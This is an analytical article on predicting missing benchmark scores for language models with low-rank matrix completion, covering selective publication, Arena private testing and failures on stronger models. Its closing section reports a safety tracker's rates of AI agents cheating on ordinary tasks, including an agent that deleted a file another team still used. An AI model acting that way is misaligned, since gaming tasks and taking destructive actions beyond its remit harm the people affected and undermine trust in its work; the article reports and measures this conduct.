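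Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 points. On an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, it was 4.4 points.

### What the factors add to the offsets

Simple averages already achieve part of this accuracy. The table shows the median error as a percentage of the true score, for methods that also use log-odds.

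| Prediction | Median percentage error |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's average | 15.6% |
| The model's average standardised score | 11.8% |
| Average of the most similar models | 9.4% |
| Soft-Impute at rank 2 | 8.5% |
| BenchPress | 7.8% |

The second row shows what BenchPress would predict from its offsets alone. Standardisation has already set every benchmark's average to zero, so the benchmark offsets add nothing, and the method predicts that a model will be as far above or below average on the missing benchmark as it is on the others. This follows the formula in the paper's appendix. The main text describes the baseline slightly differently, as an adjustment for the model's strength percentile.

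On this reading, the model offset lowers the error by 3.7 percentage points and the two factors lower it by another 4.1. But the factors may do some of this by correcting errors in the offsets. Suppose only the strongest models have run a benchmark. An average score among them counts as zero, the same as an average score on a benchmark that weak models have also run. A strong model tested mainly against other strong models therefore gets an offset that is too low. Fitting the model and benchmark offsets jointly would correct this without any further factors, but the paper does not report such a baseline. Differences in the models' skill profiles therefore account for at most the drop in error from 11.8% to 7.8%.

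Regressions on the most closely correlated benchmarks or models were about as accurate as BenchPress but predicted only 70% to 80% of the cells. Another alternative was to show GPT-5.5 the scores of the five most similar models and ask it for a prediction. Its median error was 4.7 points when the names of models and benchmarks were hidden. The error fell to 3.5 points when the names were visible, possibly because GPT-5.5 had memorised some of the published results.

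### Five benchmarks and a new model

An evaluator with a limited budget needs to know which benchmarks to run. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a set one benchmark at a time, each time adding the one that most reduced the prediction error over the whole table. The first five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions in many subjects), the Codeforces rating, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles). Predictions from these five had a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set replaced three of them with Aider Polyglot (code editing), MATH-500 and AIME 2026 (both competition maths), and had a median error of 4.55. The best of all 53,130 possible sets of five cheap benchmarks was only slightly better, at 4.47.

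These figures are somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose the benchmarks using the same scores they measured the error on, and they warn against treating the result as a test on new data. They also counted the scores on the five chosen benchmarks as predictions with zero error. With 84 models, those benchmarks account for at most 420 of the 2,604 scores, or 16%. With that many zeros, the reported median would be only the 40th percentile of the errors on scores that BenchPress had to predict.

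A stricter test simulated the release of a new model. For each of 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1, BenchPress predicted the model's remaining scores from a few of its scores, chosen at random, and the scores of models released earlier. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

The known scores again count as errors of zero, and here they matter more. Grok 3 Beta has only 21 scores in the table, so when ten are known, the median of the 21 errors is the smallest of the 11 real prediction errors. Models with many scores give a better idea of the accuracy.

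| Model | Scores in the table | Error with 1 known | 5 known | 10 known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

For the three models with the most scores, predictions from ten known scores still had a median error of four to six points. The test also leaves out any benchmark that the older models give no basis for predicting. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* reports a related weakness in methods that predict a model's score on a whole benchmark from its results on some of the questions. These methods become much less accurate for models stronger than the ones used to fit them.

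### Which of two models is better?

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also checked how often the completed table orders two models correctly on a benchmark. They again hid half of each model's scores and looked at pairs with at least one hidden score.

| True gap between the models | Pairs | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Any gap above zero | 589,830 | 83.8% |
| At least 1 point | 561,283 | 86.3% |
| At least 2 points | 531,498 | 88.0% |
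| At least 5 points | 454,090 | 92.1% |

The paper's main finding on rankings is that 92.1% of pairs at least five points apart were ordered correctly. This leaves out the closest 23% of pairs, whose accuracy we can estimate by subtraction. About 494,000 of all the pairs were ordered correctly, including about 418,000 that were at least five points apart. That leaves about 76,000 correct out of 135,740 close pairs, or 56%, only slightly better than chance. The estimate is rough because the published percentages are medians across benchmarks and cannot be subtracted exactly.

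The median error points to a similar conclusion. If errors were normally distributed, a median of 4.6 points would mean a standard deviation of 6.8. The error in the gap between two independently predicted scores would then have a standard deviation of 6.8 × √2, or 9.6 points. If one model is really three points better, the predictions would put it ahead 62% of the time, rising to 85% if it is ten points better.

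A three-point gap between neighbouring models is realistic, because a typical benchmark in the table has 20 scores, which would be about three points apart if they were spread evenly over 60 points. Leading models are often closer. On the median benchmark, the completed table recovered only 72.4% of the models in the true top tenth.

An evaluator who runs only a few benchmarks should expect accuracy below 92.1%, because the test that produced that figure left half of each model's scores visible. With GPQA Diamond alone, BenchPress correctly ordered 78.9% of pairs at least five points apart. With five benchmarks chosen to preserve rankings, the figure was 86.3%, and with ten it was 88.9%. All three figures count the chosen benchmarks' own scores as known.

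### Trust scores and intervals

Some predictions are much more reliable than others. BenchPress uses a small neural network to give each one a risk score, which estimates its likely error. The score is based on how much the prediction changes under other penalties and completion methods, and on how well the table supports it, for example how many scores the model and the benchmark have, and whether another model or benchmark closely tracks them. Among the 20% of predictions with the lowest risk scores, the median error was 1.83 points.

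BenchPress converts the risk score into a trust probability, which is easier to interpret. It groups hidden scores of similar risk and counts how many of their predictions were within a chosen number of points of the true score.

A conformal method sets the width of the 90% intervals from the actual errors on other hidden scores. It divides each error by the risk score for that prediction and finds the value that 90% of the ratios do not exceed. If this value is 4, a prediction of 70 with a risk score of 3 gets an interval of 70 ± 12.

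The 90% intervals are about 27 points wide, or 13.5 points each way. Running the benchmark on a random sample of 36 questions would give an equally wide interval for a model that answers 60% of questions correctly. It would also measure the model's performance on that benchmark directly, so it would reveal an unexpected strength or weakness.

In a separate test on 23 benchmarks, 80% prediction intervals contained the true score 80% of the time. Their median width fell from 32 points to 23 as the number of models with known scores on the benchmark rose from five to 20. The 80% coverage is an average over many model-benchmark pairs and may not hold for a particular model or benchmark. The test also used only published scores, and unpublished ones may be harder to predict.

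The intervals do not apply to the difference between two models' scores. If the two errors were independent and roughly normal, a 90% interval for the difference would extend 13.5 × √2, or about 19 points, each way. It would be narrower if both predictions tended to err in the same direction, as they might for two similar models, and wider if they tended to err in opposite directions. An evaluator who assumes nothing about how the errors are related can combine two 95% intervals, since both will contain the true scores at least 90% of the time. Each is about 35 points wide, so the interval for the difference would extend about 35 points each way. A less conservative approach would be to apply the conformal method to errors in the predicted differences, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos report intervals only for single scores.

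### Other ways to choose and predict

Which benchmarks to run is a question in its own right. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, compares rules for choosing them on 11 score matrices. To predict the missing scores, he uses linear regression based on the correlations between benchmarks. His preferred rule, facility location, gives a set of benchmarks the value

sum over all benchmarks of (highest correlation with a benchmark in the set),

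with negative correlations counted as zero. It then adds whichever benchmark raises this total most. Each benchmark needs only one good stand-in, so after choosing one of three near-identical chemistry tests, the rule gains little from choosing another.

Older rules from sensor placement instead choose the benchmarks that carry the most information, but these may not be the best ones for predicting the rest. The entropy rule picks the benchmark that the current set predicts worst, even if it helps to predict no others. The mutual-information rule can pick a second chemistry test because a third one predicts it well. Smola found that facility location was never significantly worse than these rules and was significantly better in about half to two thirds of the comparisons. Replacing the regression with low-rank matrix completion did not significantly improve the predictions from the benchmarks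 that facility location chose.

One of his matrices was an earlier version of the BenchPress data, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks. He describes it as limited by estimation, because too few models have scores on the same benchmarks. With a third of the cells filled at random, two benchmarks would have about nine models in common. If their true correlation were 0.5, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.26, so it could easily be close to zero or one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give an example from their own table, where a correlation of 0.99 between an office-work benchmark and a web-search benchmark rests on five models, all among the strongest.

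MatrixFormer, a neural network released in October 2026, may work better with so little data. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, trained it on more than a million artificial tables, many of them low rank, with various patterns of gaps. It fills in a new table without further training. They tested it on the same earlier BenchPress data, hiding the scores of about a tenth of the models at a time and then revealing whatever scores those models had on up to 15 benchmarks. They chose these benchmarks using the entropy, mutual-information and random rules from the first version of Smola's paper.

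With 15 benchmarks chosen by mutual information, MatrixFormer's root-mean-square error was 0.91 standard deviations, compared with 1.18 for Smola's regression. MatrixFormer was clearly better, but the regression is a weak baseline that did little better than predicting each benchmark's average. MatrixFormer's error is still large, at about 14 points on a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. It isn't comparable with BenchPress's median error of 4.6, because a root-mean-square error gives large misses much more weight than a median does. Saha and colleagues did not test BenchPress's predictor, so the experiment does not show whether it is better or worse than MatrixFormer.

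On a complete table of 5,452 models' scores on the 57 MMLU subjects, the regression was slightly more accurate than MatrixFormer (an error of 0.27 compared with 0.29). A more flexible predictor therefore seems to help mainly when the correlations are hard to estimate.

### Using stored answers as well as scores

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, November 2026) predicts missing scores using the text of models' answers, most of which a score discards. The method turns every question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It treats two models as similar if they gave similar answers to similar questions, even if they never answered the same question. It then places each model in an eight-dimensional space and predicts a model's missing score on a benchmark from the scores of the five nearest models that were run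 on it.

The BenchPress table contains no answers, so they used two other collections, HELM (93 models and 18 tasks) and Every Eval Ever (45 models and 16 tasks). They compared their method with low-rank completion on tasks the model had not attempted, excluding all other models by the same developer. About half of the remaining cells had data. The results table shows the mean error in points.

| | HELM, 10 models | HELM, 93 models | Every Eval Ever, 10 models | Every Eval Ever, 45 models |
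|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank completion | 13.9 | 10.5 | 10.9 | 9.6 |
| Stored answers | 12.0 | 10.4 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| Both combined | 12.0 | 10.0 | 8.1 | 6.9 |

Stored answers helped most when there were few models to estimate factors from. With all 93 HELM models, the combined method's advantage over low-rank completion was not significant, but on Every Eval Ever, the combined method was more accurate on every task even with all 45 models.

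Helm and colleagues also measured how accurate a model's score is when it answers only a few random questions from each task. With eight questions per task and no predictions, the mean error was 9.2 points on HELM and 8.1 on Every Eval Ever, lower than low-rank completion achieved on either collection. Adding predictions from stored answers reduced the errors to 7.3 and 5.0 points.

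## What happens when the missing scores are missing for a reason?

If developers leave out weak results, low-rank estimates of the missing scores will be too high, and more published scores will not correct them. Matrix completion uses only the known scores. It can handle gaps that arise by chance or for a reason recorded in the table, such as a model's release date, but not gaps that depend on the missing scores themselves.

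### Accidents, recorded reasons and withheld results

Some scores are missing for reasons unrelated to what they would have been, such as a server timing out or an evaluator reaching a limit on requests. Statisticians call such scores missing completely at random. These gaps make estimates less precise but do not bias them.

Other scores are missing for reasons that the recorded data capture, such as a model's release date. Suppose ten older models would each score 40 on a benchmark and ten newer ones would each score 70, so the average of all twenty is 55. If we have scores for only two older and eight newer models, their plain average is 64. Since we know the release dates, we can average each group separately and weight the groups equally, which gives 55. A low-rank fit makes a similar adjustment using the tested models' scores on other benchmarks. This case is usually called "missing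 at random", which is confusing because the gaps are random only among models with the same recorded features.

When a developer omits weak results, the chance that a score is reported depends on the score itself, even among models whose recorded data are identical. Statisticians call these scores missing not at random.

It isn't always obvious which case applies. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates all three cases on question-level matrices. It lists safety refusals among the random causes of empty answers, but also uses questions that trigger safety mechanisms as an example of data missing not at random. If a model refuses only dangerous chemistry questions, its remaining answers may be a poor measure of its chemistry ability.

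### A developer that publishes its better half

Suppose a developer runs a new model on 40 benchmarks. The model's general level predicts a score of 60 on each, and we'll call this predicted score the trend. The actual scores are normally distributed around the trend with a standard deviation of 3.75 points. The developer publishes the 20 scores above the trend, which average 63, and withholds the 20 below it, which average 57. A rival model scores 62 on every benchmark, and its developer publishes all 40 scores.

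| Average score | 20 published benchmarks | 20 withheld benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| New model, actual | 63 | 57 |
| New model, completed table | 63 | 63 |
| Rival, actual | 62 | 62 |

The published scores look like those of a model whose general level is 63, so matrix completion fills in every missing score with about 63. BenchPress would do much the same, because its predictions start from a model's average on its known benchmarks. For the withheld benchmarks, the predictions are 6 points too high, 3 because the general level is inflated and 3 because the withheld scores are below the trend. On these benchmarks, the completed table puts the new model one point ahead of its rival, when it is really five points behind. Predictions for benchmarks that the developer never ran are 3 points too high, because only the inflated general level affects them.

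Adding more scores selected in the same way narrows the confidence interval without making the estimate more accurate. With 20 published scores, a 95% interval for the model's general level is 63 ± 1.0, but the true level is 60. If the developer ran 400 benchmarks and published the 200 best scores, the interval would be 63 ± 0.3.

Withholding fewer scores does not make the missing ones easier to predict. If the developer omits only the worst four of the 40, the published average is 0.7 points above the trend. But the four missing scores average 6.6 points below it, so the predictions for them are on average 7.3 points too high.

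If every developer publishes only the better half of its scores, the predictions for two withheld scores are too high by the same amount, so the predicted gap between them is correct on average. But if one developer has published its score and the other has not, the comparison is biased by 6 points in favour of the model with the withheld score.

Completion methods are usually tested by hiding known cells at random and predicting them, which cannot reveal any of this. If we hide one of the 20 published scores and predict it from the other 19, the prediction is about 63, the average of the published scores. The median error would be 1.6 points on hidden published scores and 5.5 points on withheld ones. A 90% interval based on the errors for hidden scores would run from 59.8 to 66.2 and contain only about 4% of the withheld scores.

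Real developers are unlikely to follow such a sharp rule, so these numbers illustrate how the error arises but don't estimate its typical size. But the accuracy figures Zeng and Papailiopoulos report for BenchPress have the same limitation, because they also come from hiding published scores.

### What the gaps in public tables look like

Roughly four in five scores in the BenchPress table come from materials published by model developers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also state that about half come from a source other than the developer of the model being scored. Both figures can be right if about three in ten scores come from a rival's announcement, since companies often list competitors' results beside their own. Scores reported by rivals may be selected in the opposite direction from self-reported ones, because a company has reason to choose benchmarks on which its rivals do worse.

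Model announcements differ greatly in which benchmarks they include. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one release. Even the most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Baack and colleagues argue that companies choose benchmarks to tell a story of progress. Withholding weak results could produce this pattern, but so could building models for different uses. The study covers only announcements, and a result missing from one may appear in a technical report.

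Whether a score is missing can depend on what the benchmark measures. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks such as MMLU and SWE-bench, but responsible-AI benchmarking is not keeping up.

The scores that developers publish seem mostly accurate. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on eight leading models and found no significant differences from the published scores. The seven scores reported by developers were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, a difference that chance could explain. The eighth developer, Mistral, had not reported a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch AI used a third party's result. That model had the lowest score of the eight. Published scores can therefore be accurate even if developers publish selectively, though we can't tell from one case why a score was missing.

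Third parties rarely supply the missing scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 results and found that, for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on openly available models. Only eight included any third-party evaluation, and 22 copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports.

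The people who compile a table can also introduce selection. When a model has scores under several settings, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) keeps the highest. If two settings are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, taking the higher one adds about 1.7 points on average. This favors models with more reported settings.

### Uneven votes and private tests on Arena

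Arena's votes are uneven mostly for recorded reasons. In the data Li and colleagues used, the largest category is seven times the size of the smallest because users choose the prompts. Popular models also appear in more battles.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Arena included some companies' models in battles far more often than others' from January to March 2025. Individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve the experience for users. If so, the sampling depends on scores already estimated from earlier votes, and its main effect is to make estimates for the other models less precise.

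Removing models from the site can cause more serious problems. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. If too few common opponents link a retired model to newer ones, its Bradley-Terry score relative to theirs is estimated from very little data.

When companies test models privately, whether a score is missing can depend on the score itself. In the month before it released Llama 4, Meta tested 27 variants on Arena under anonymous names, and companies did not have to publish the results of every variant. Arena said it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that the unpublished scores would help people judge how well a company builds models.

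The two sides disagree about how much private testing inflates scores. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at Cohere, which submits models to Arena, simulated gains of 50 to 100 points from testing ten or twenty variants. Arena replied that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. In its own simulation of identical variants, the gain was about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar result. With 3,000 votes in even matches, a score has a standard error of about 6 points on Arena's public scale, and the highest of 50 such scores would be about 14 points too high on average.

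Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, and chance easily explains a 17-point gap. But a company that published the higher of two such scores would still gain about 6 points on average.

New votes after release gradually remove this gain. If a company tested more than ten variants at once, Arena plans to mark the model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes. But variants can also differ in quality, and Arena argues in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that one purpose of a benchmark is to help select the best one.

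That is a reasonable defence of Arena's own ranking, but the selection can still mislead a low-rank fit. The company chose the variant for its Arena score, so that score is probably higher than the model's general level would predict. Using it to fill in the model's missing scores will tend to overestimate them, and new votes won't correct this.

### Weighting the scores that are known

Inverse-probability weighting, which Li and colleagues use for uneven votes, can also correct for selective publication if the evaluator knows how likely each score was to be published. Suppose the developer in the worked example publishes 90% of the scores above its trend and 10% of those below. The table then has 18 scores averaging 63 and two averaging 57, which average 62.4 overall. Weighting each score by one over its probability of publication makes the two groups count equally and brings the average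 back to 60.

The two low scores now carry half the weight, so the estimate is much noisier. The 20 weighted scores are about as informative as seven equally weighted ones. The estimate also depends on the assumed probabilities. If the evaluator assumed a 20% chance of publishing a low score instead of 10%, the estimate would be 61. The evaluator can't determine these probabilities from the published scores alone.

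Weighting works only if every relevant cell has some chance of being observed, as Li and colleagues assume for votes. This condition fails when a developer would never publish a poor result on a benchmark, because there are then no low scores to give extra weight to.

### Modelling the gaps along with the scores

An alternative is to treat the pattern of gaps as data. In *Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) add a second table with 1 for every known cell and 0 for every missing one. They assume that the log-odds of a cell being known are also low rank, and that the two tables can share some latent factors. Their method avoids dividing by small probabilities, which they warn makes weighted estimates unstable when few cells are known.

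In film ratings, for example, a person's tastes affect both which films they rate and how highly, while a film's availability on a streaming service affects only whether they rate it. Similarly, a company that specialises in coding may score well on coding benchmarks and also publish more coding results. The number of coding results it publishes is then evidence of its coding strength, in addition to the scores. In simulations and on real data, the joint model predicted missing entries more accurately than competing methods.

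But this joint model assumes that whether a score is missing depends on the latent factors, whereas the developer in the worked example chooses which scores to report based on the part of each score that the factors don't explain. The model is fitted by minimising squared errors over the known scores, which works if those errors average zero. In the example, the known scores average 3 points above the trend, so the model would probably still estimate a general level of about 63.

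A different statistical model could make publication depend directly on the score, but the data could not fully test it. Suppose an evaluated model has 20 published scores averaging 63 and no published scores on another 20 benchmarks. Its developer may have withheld 20 scores averaging 57, or nobody may have run those benchmarks and the model would average 63 on them. The published data fit both explanations equally well. The published scores might show a suspicious cut-off at 60, but an analyst can interpret it only by assuming how the full set of scores would be distributed.

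### Running a random sample of the missing cells

The most direct remedy is to pick some of the missing cells at random, run those tests and compare the results with the predictions. The average difference is an unbiased estimate of the average error over all the missing cells, no matter why they are missing. In the worked example, running five of the 20 withheld benchmarks would show an average shortfall of about 6 points, with a standard error of about 1 point.

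Real predictions are less consistent. If their errors have a standard deviation of 6.8 points, the rough figure for BenchPress in the previous section, the evaluator needs about 21 cells for a 3-point bias to equal two standard errors. The evaluator can then subtract the estimated bias from the other predictions, much as CollabEval corrects predictions for single questions. Developers may select their results in different ways, so a sample spread over the whole table can reveal a bias without showing which models benefit. Finding a 3-point bias in one developer's scores would take about 21 of that developer's missing cells.

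The new results also need to be comparable with the published ones. Rerunning a few published cells in the same way as the new ones would show how much of any difference comes from the test setup. Some missing cells may be impossible to run because the model has been withdrawn or the benchmark is private. The evaluator should count these separately, since replacing them with cells that are easier to run would make the sample selective again.

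Correcting the average error still leaves individual predictions uncertain. Running two models on a benchmark is a simpler way to compare them on it than predicting their scores.

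## Which models and tasks does a low-rank fit get wrong?

A low-rank fit is least reliable for models and tasks that differ from the rest of the table. It understates a strength that a model shows on only one task, can be far off for models stronger than any in the data, and can make a test of behaviour look like another test of ability. These errors would remain even if developers published every score.

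### A strength on a single task

Suppose a developer trains a model specially for maths, which raises its maths score by 15 points and leaves its other scores unchanged. In the 30-by-10 table of rank 3 from earlier, the low-rank estimate of an average cell gives that cell's own score a weight of 0.37. The rest of the estimate comes from other cells, which don't contain the gain. The fit therefore shrinks a real exception by the same factor as noise, and the estimated maths score rises by only 15 × 0.37, or about 5.6 points.

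The fit also changes estimates that should have stayed the same. By the tangent-space formula, the model's estimates on the other nine tasks typically move by about 2 points, rising on tasks with weights similar to those of maths and falling on tasks with opposite weights. Other models' maths estimates typically move by about 0.6 points.

This biases a comparison and can hide the model's lead. Suppose the model would have tied with a rival at maths without the special training, the two have unrelated profiles, and each score has a standard error of 5 points. The per-task estimate of the gap averages 15 points, with a 95% interval of about 14 points each way, so it usually shows that the model is ahead. The low-rank estimate averages 5.6 points, and its interval of 8.4 points each way usually includes zero and contains the true gap only about 40% of the time.

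The low-rank estimate is still more accurate when the exception is small. In this example, it has a lower squared error than the per-task estimate for exceptions of less than about 9 points.

The fit does not distinguish real exceptions from noise. Here the measured maths score is on average 9.4 points above the fitted one. Noise alone gives such differences a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a table of 300 cells would contain about five differences at least this large by chance. To find out which this is, the evaluator needs to run the model on more maths questions. Even then, the estimate improves only if the fit gives more weight to scores based on more questions. If nobody has run the model on maths, the table contains no evidence of the gain.

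Hardy and colleagues found that some post-training practices (ways of training a model further after its initial training) can raise scores on some benchmarks and lower them on others. A fit dominated by a general factor would instead predict that a model that improves on one benchmark also improves on the others.

### Models stronger than all earlier ones

Evaluators often test a new model because it may be better than its predecessors. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* shows that many prediction methods fail when the new model is better. The study compares 11 ways of estimating a model's accuracy on a whole benchmark from a few of its questions, using 19 benchmarks with results from at least 84 models each. In one test, the researchers chose the past models at random. In the other, they used the weakest half as past models and the strongest 30% as new ones. The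 table shows the average error in points for five of the methods.

| Method | Random split, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the answers | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Low-rank completion | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Regression on past models' results | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Predictions corrected with a random sample | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

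Low-rank completion was better than a plain average when the new models resembled the old ones, but its error was three times as large when the new models were stronger than the old ones. With four times as many questions, the plain average's error fell by more than half, while the error of low-rank completion fell by less than a fifth, so most of that error is bias.

This bias could come from questions that every earlier model got wrong. Such a question's column in the table contains only zeros, so a linear fit predicts that the new model will get it wrong too. If 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions are like this and the new model can answer 40% of those 300, predicting zero for all of them would make its estimated accuracy 12 percentage points too low.

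The method in the last row of the table uses the same kind of correction as CollabEval. With 50 questions, its error stayed below the plain average's because the random sample makes it possible to detect when the predictions are wrong, but its advantage shrank from about 30% to 13%.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, repeated the test with 30 past models and a tenth of the questions from each of seven benchmarks. Their best method picks questions that are informative about the total score but overlap little with one another, then fits a regression. For stronger models, its root-mean-square error rose from 1.9 points to 11.4, while that of a plain random sample rose from 3.5 to 3.8.

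These tests are harder than predicting scores for a typical release, because they leave out the models ranked between the two groups. When Bowyer and colleagues removed this gap by using the weakest 70% of models as past models, the error was still 8.6 points.

If all the errors in the harsher test were in the same direction, they would average 10.5 points and vary around that average by only about 4. A comparison between a new model and an old one would then be biased by about 10 points, but most of the bias would cancel in a comparison between two new models. Even so, the method ordered the new models badly. Its rank correlations imply that it put about 76% of pairs in the right order, compared with 92% in the ordinary test. With a plain random sample, the figure was about 88% in both tests.

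Coming from an unfamiliar developer affected a model's prediction error much less than having a level of strength unlike that of the models in the past data. When Bowyer and colleagues removed a whole model family from the past data and predicted its members' scores, their best method had an error of 1.92 points, almost the same as before.

The evidence is less worrying for whole benchmarks. BenchPress predicted the scores of newly released models fairly well from those of older ones, but many of the new models had close competitors in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept that the scaling method of Ruan and colleagues is better suited to cases where only weaker models are available, although its error on the BenchPress table was larger (5.9 points, compared with 4.6 for BenchPress).

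### Floors and ceilings

Item response theory did much better than low-rank completion on stronger models, although both use latent factors. One likely reason is that item response theory works with log-odds, while low-rank completion works directly with right and wrong answers. Because percentages cannot go below 0 or above 100, scores on an easy test and a hard one follow a curve instead of a straight line.

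Suppose four models differ in a single ability, and two benchmarks measure only that ability. If the models have abilities of −2, 0, 2 and 4 and the benchmarks have difficulties of −2 and 2, the Rasch model gives these scores:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Model 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Model 3 | 98% | 50% |
| Model 4 | 99.8% | 88% |

The weaker models differ mainly on the easy benchmark and the stronger ones mainly on the hard benchmark. A principal component analysis of these percentages gives a second factor that explains about 9% of the variance, with the first and last models at one end and the middle two at the other. Like the extra factor in the earlier Rasch example, this one comes entirely from the scale.

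Predictions are least accurate for strong models. A straight line through the first two models' scores rises 10 points on the hard benchmark for every 38 on the easy one, so it predicts that Model 3 will score about 15% on the hard benchmark, when the true score is 50%. The prediction would be exact in log-odds, because the two benchmarks always differ by 4 on that scale.

Log-odds, by contrast, magnify noise near 0% and 100%. If Model 3 scores 98% on the easy benchmark, its predicted score on the hard one is 47%, but if it scores 99%, the prediction rises to 64%. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, randomness in a model's answers can change a score by 1 to 3 points from one run to the next, so scores on a nearly solved benchmark are of very little use for predicting scores on a harder one. This noise makes a comparison less precise but doesn't favour either model.

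Perfect scores are also a problem because their log-odds are infinite. BenchPress moves them slightly below 100%. The size of that adjustment matters, because counting 100% as 99.9% gives log-odds of 6.9, while counting it as 99% gives 4.6.

Random guessing scores about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and log-odds do not account for this floor unless the analyst first adjusts for guessing. Models near the floor may differ in ability, but their scores don't show the difference, just as scores on the easy benchmark barely show it for Models 3 and 4.

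### Few scores and few similar models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible reasons why BenchPress predicts some scores better than others. They tested some by checking whether a feature such as model size was associated with larger errors, and others by removing part of the data and measuring how the errors changed. Eight reasons were significant for both percentage errors and errors in points.

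Predictions were worse for benchmarks with widely spread scores or few scored models, and when the researchers removed every benchmark that had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the target benchmark. They were also worse for weaker models, models with few known scores, models not trained to reason step by step, and models that had no close match (another model with a correlation of at least 0.95). Data from the oldest third of models gave worse predictions than data from the middle third. Errors for individual models differed by a factor of about 40.

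Most strong models in this table had similarly strong competitors in the data, which may explain why they were easier to predict, seemingly contrary to the previous tests. The scale may also contribute, since the same error in log-odds is fewer percentage points near 100%.

Surprisingly, benchmarks and models that fitted the rank-2 pattern better were not significantly easier to predict. This is weak evidence that fit is unimportant, because the researchers measured fit after replacing every missing score with the benchmark's average. More than three quarters of the scores were missing, so the measure depends heavily on which ones they were.

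Helm and colleagues found that, with ten HELM models, the mean error of low-rank completion rose from 13.9 to 20.8 points when the share of known cells fell from about half to a fifth.

Sparse data mostly make a comparison less precise, but they can also bias it. BenchPress penalises large factors, so with little data its predictions stay close to a model's general level. If two models have the same general level and only a few known scores, but one is unusually good at coding and the other unusually bad, the fit will predict similar coding scores for both.

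### Does behaviour follow ability?

A new benchmark is harder to predict when no other benchmark in the table correlates closely with it. A closely correlated benchmark from another category can be as useful as one from the same category, so a new kind of task is not necessarily hard to predict. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed all the other benchmarks in a target's category, such as maths, the prediction errors did not change significantly.

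Tests of behaviour may be of this kind, because they measure what a model does rather than what it can do. Of the 132 benchmarks with an identified best match, the hardest to predict from that match was a safety benchmark from the OLMES suite. Its best match was HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. The correlation was 0.62, so HumanEval scores account for only 38% (0.62²) of the variation in the safety scores. The median benchmark had a correlation of 0.97 with its best match.

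Filling in a table's missing scores can make such a benchmark seem to follow the general factor more closely than it does. In the table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos completed at rank 2, all 133 benchmarks, including the safety benchmark, had weights of the same sign on the general factor. But if a benchmark has only eight known scores, the other 76 are predictions that depend heavily on each model's general level, so they will tend to follow the general factor whether or not the real scores would. The researchers also checked the reported scores alone, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with the general factor. This is better evidence, but most of those benchmarks measure ability, so it provides little evidence about behaviour.

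Cheating rates offer a newer test of where a low-rank fit goes wrong. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It reports how often agents built on each of 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

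Cheating rates partly follow model ability. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the strongest models. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs. Openly available models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). But two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated even more, in 50.9% and 62.8% of runs.

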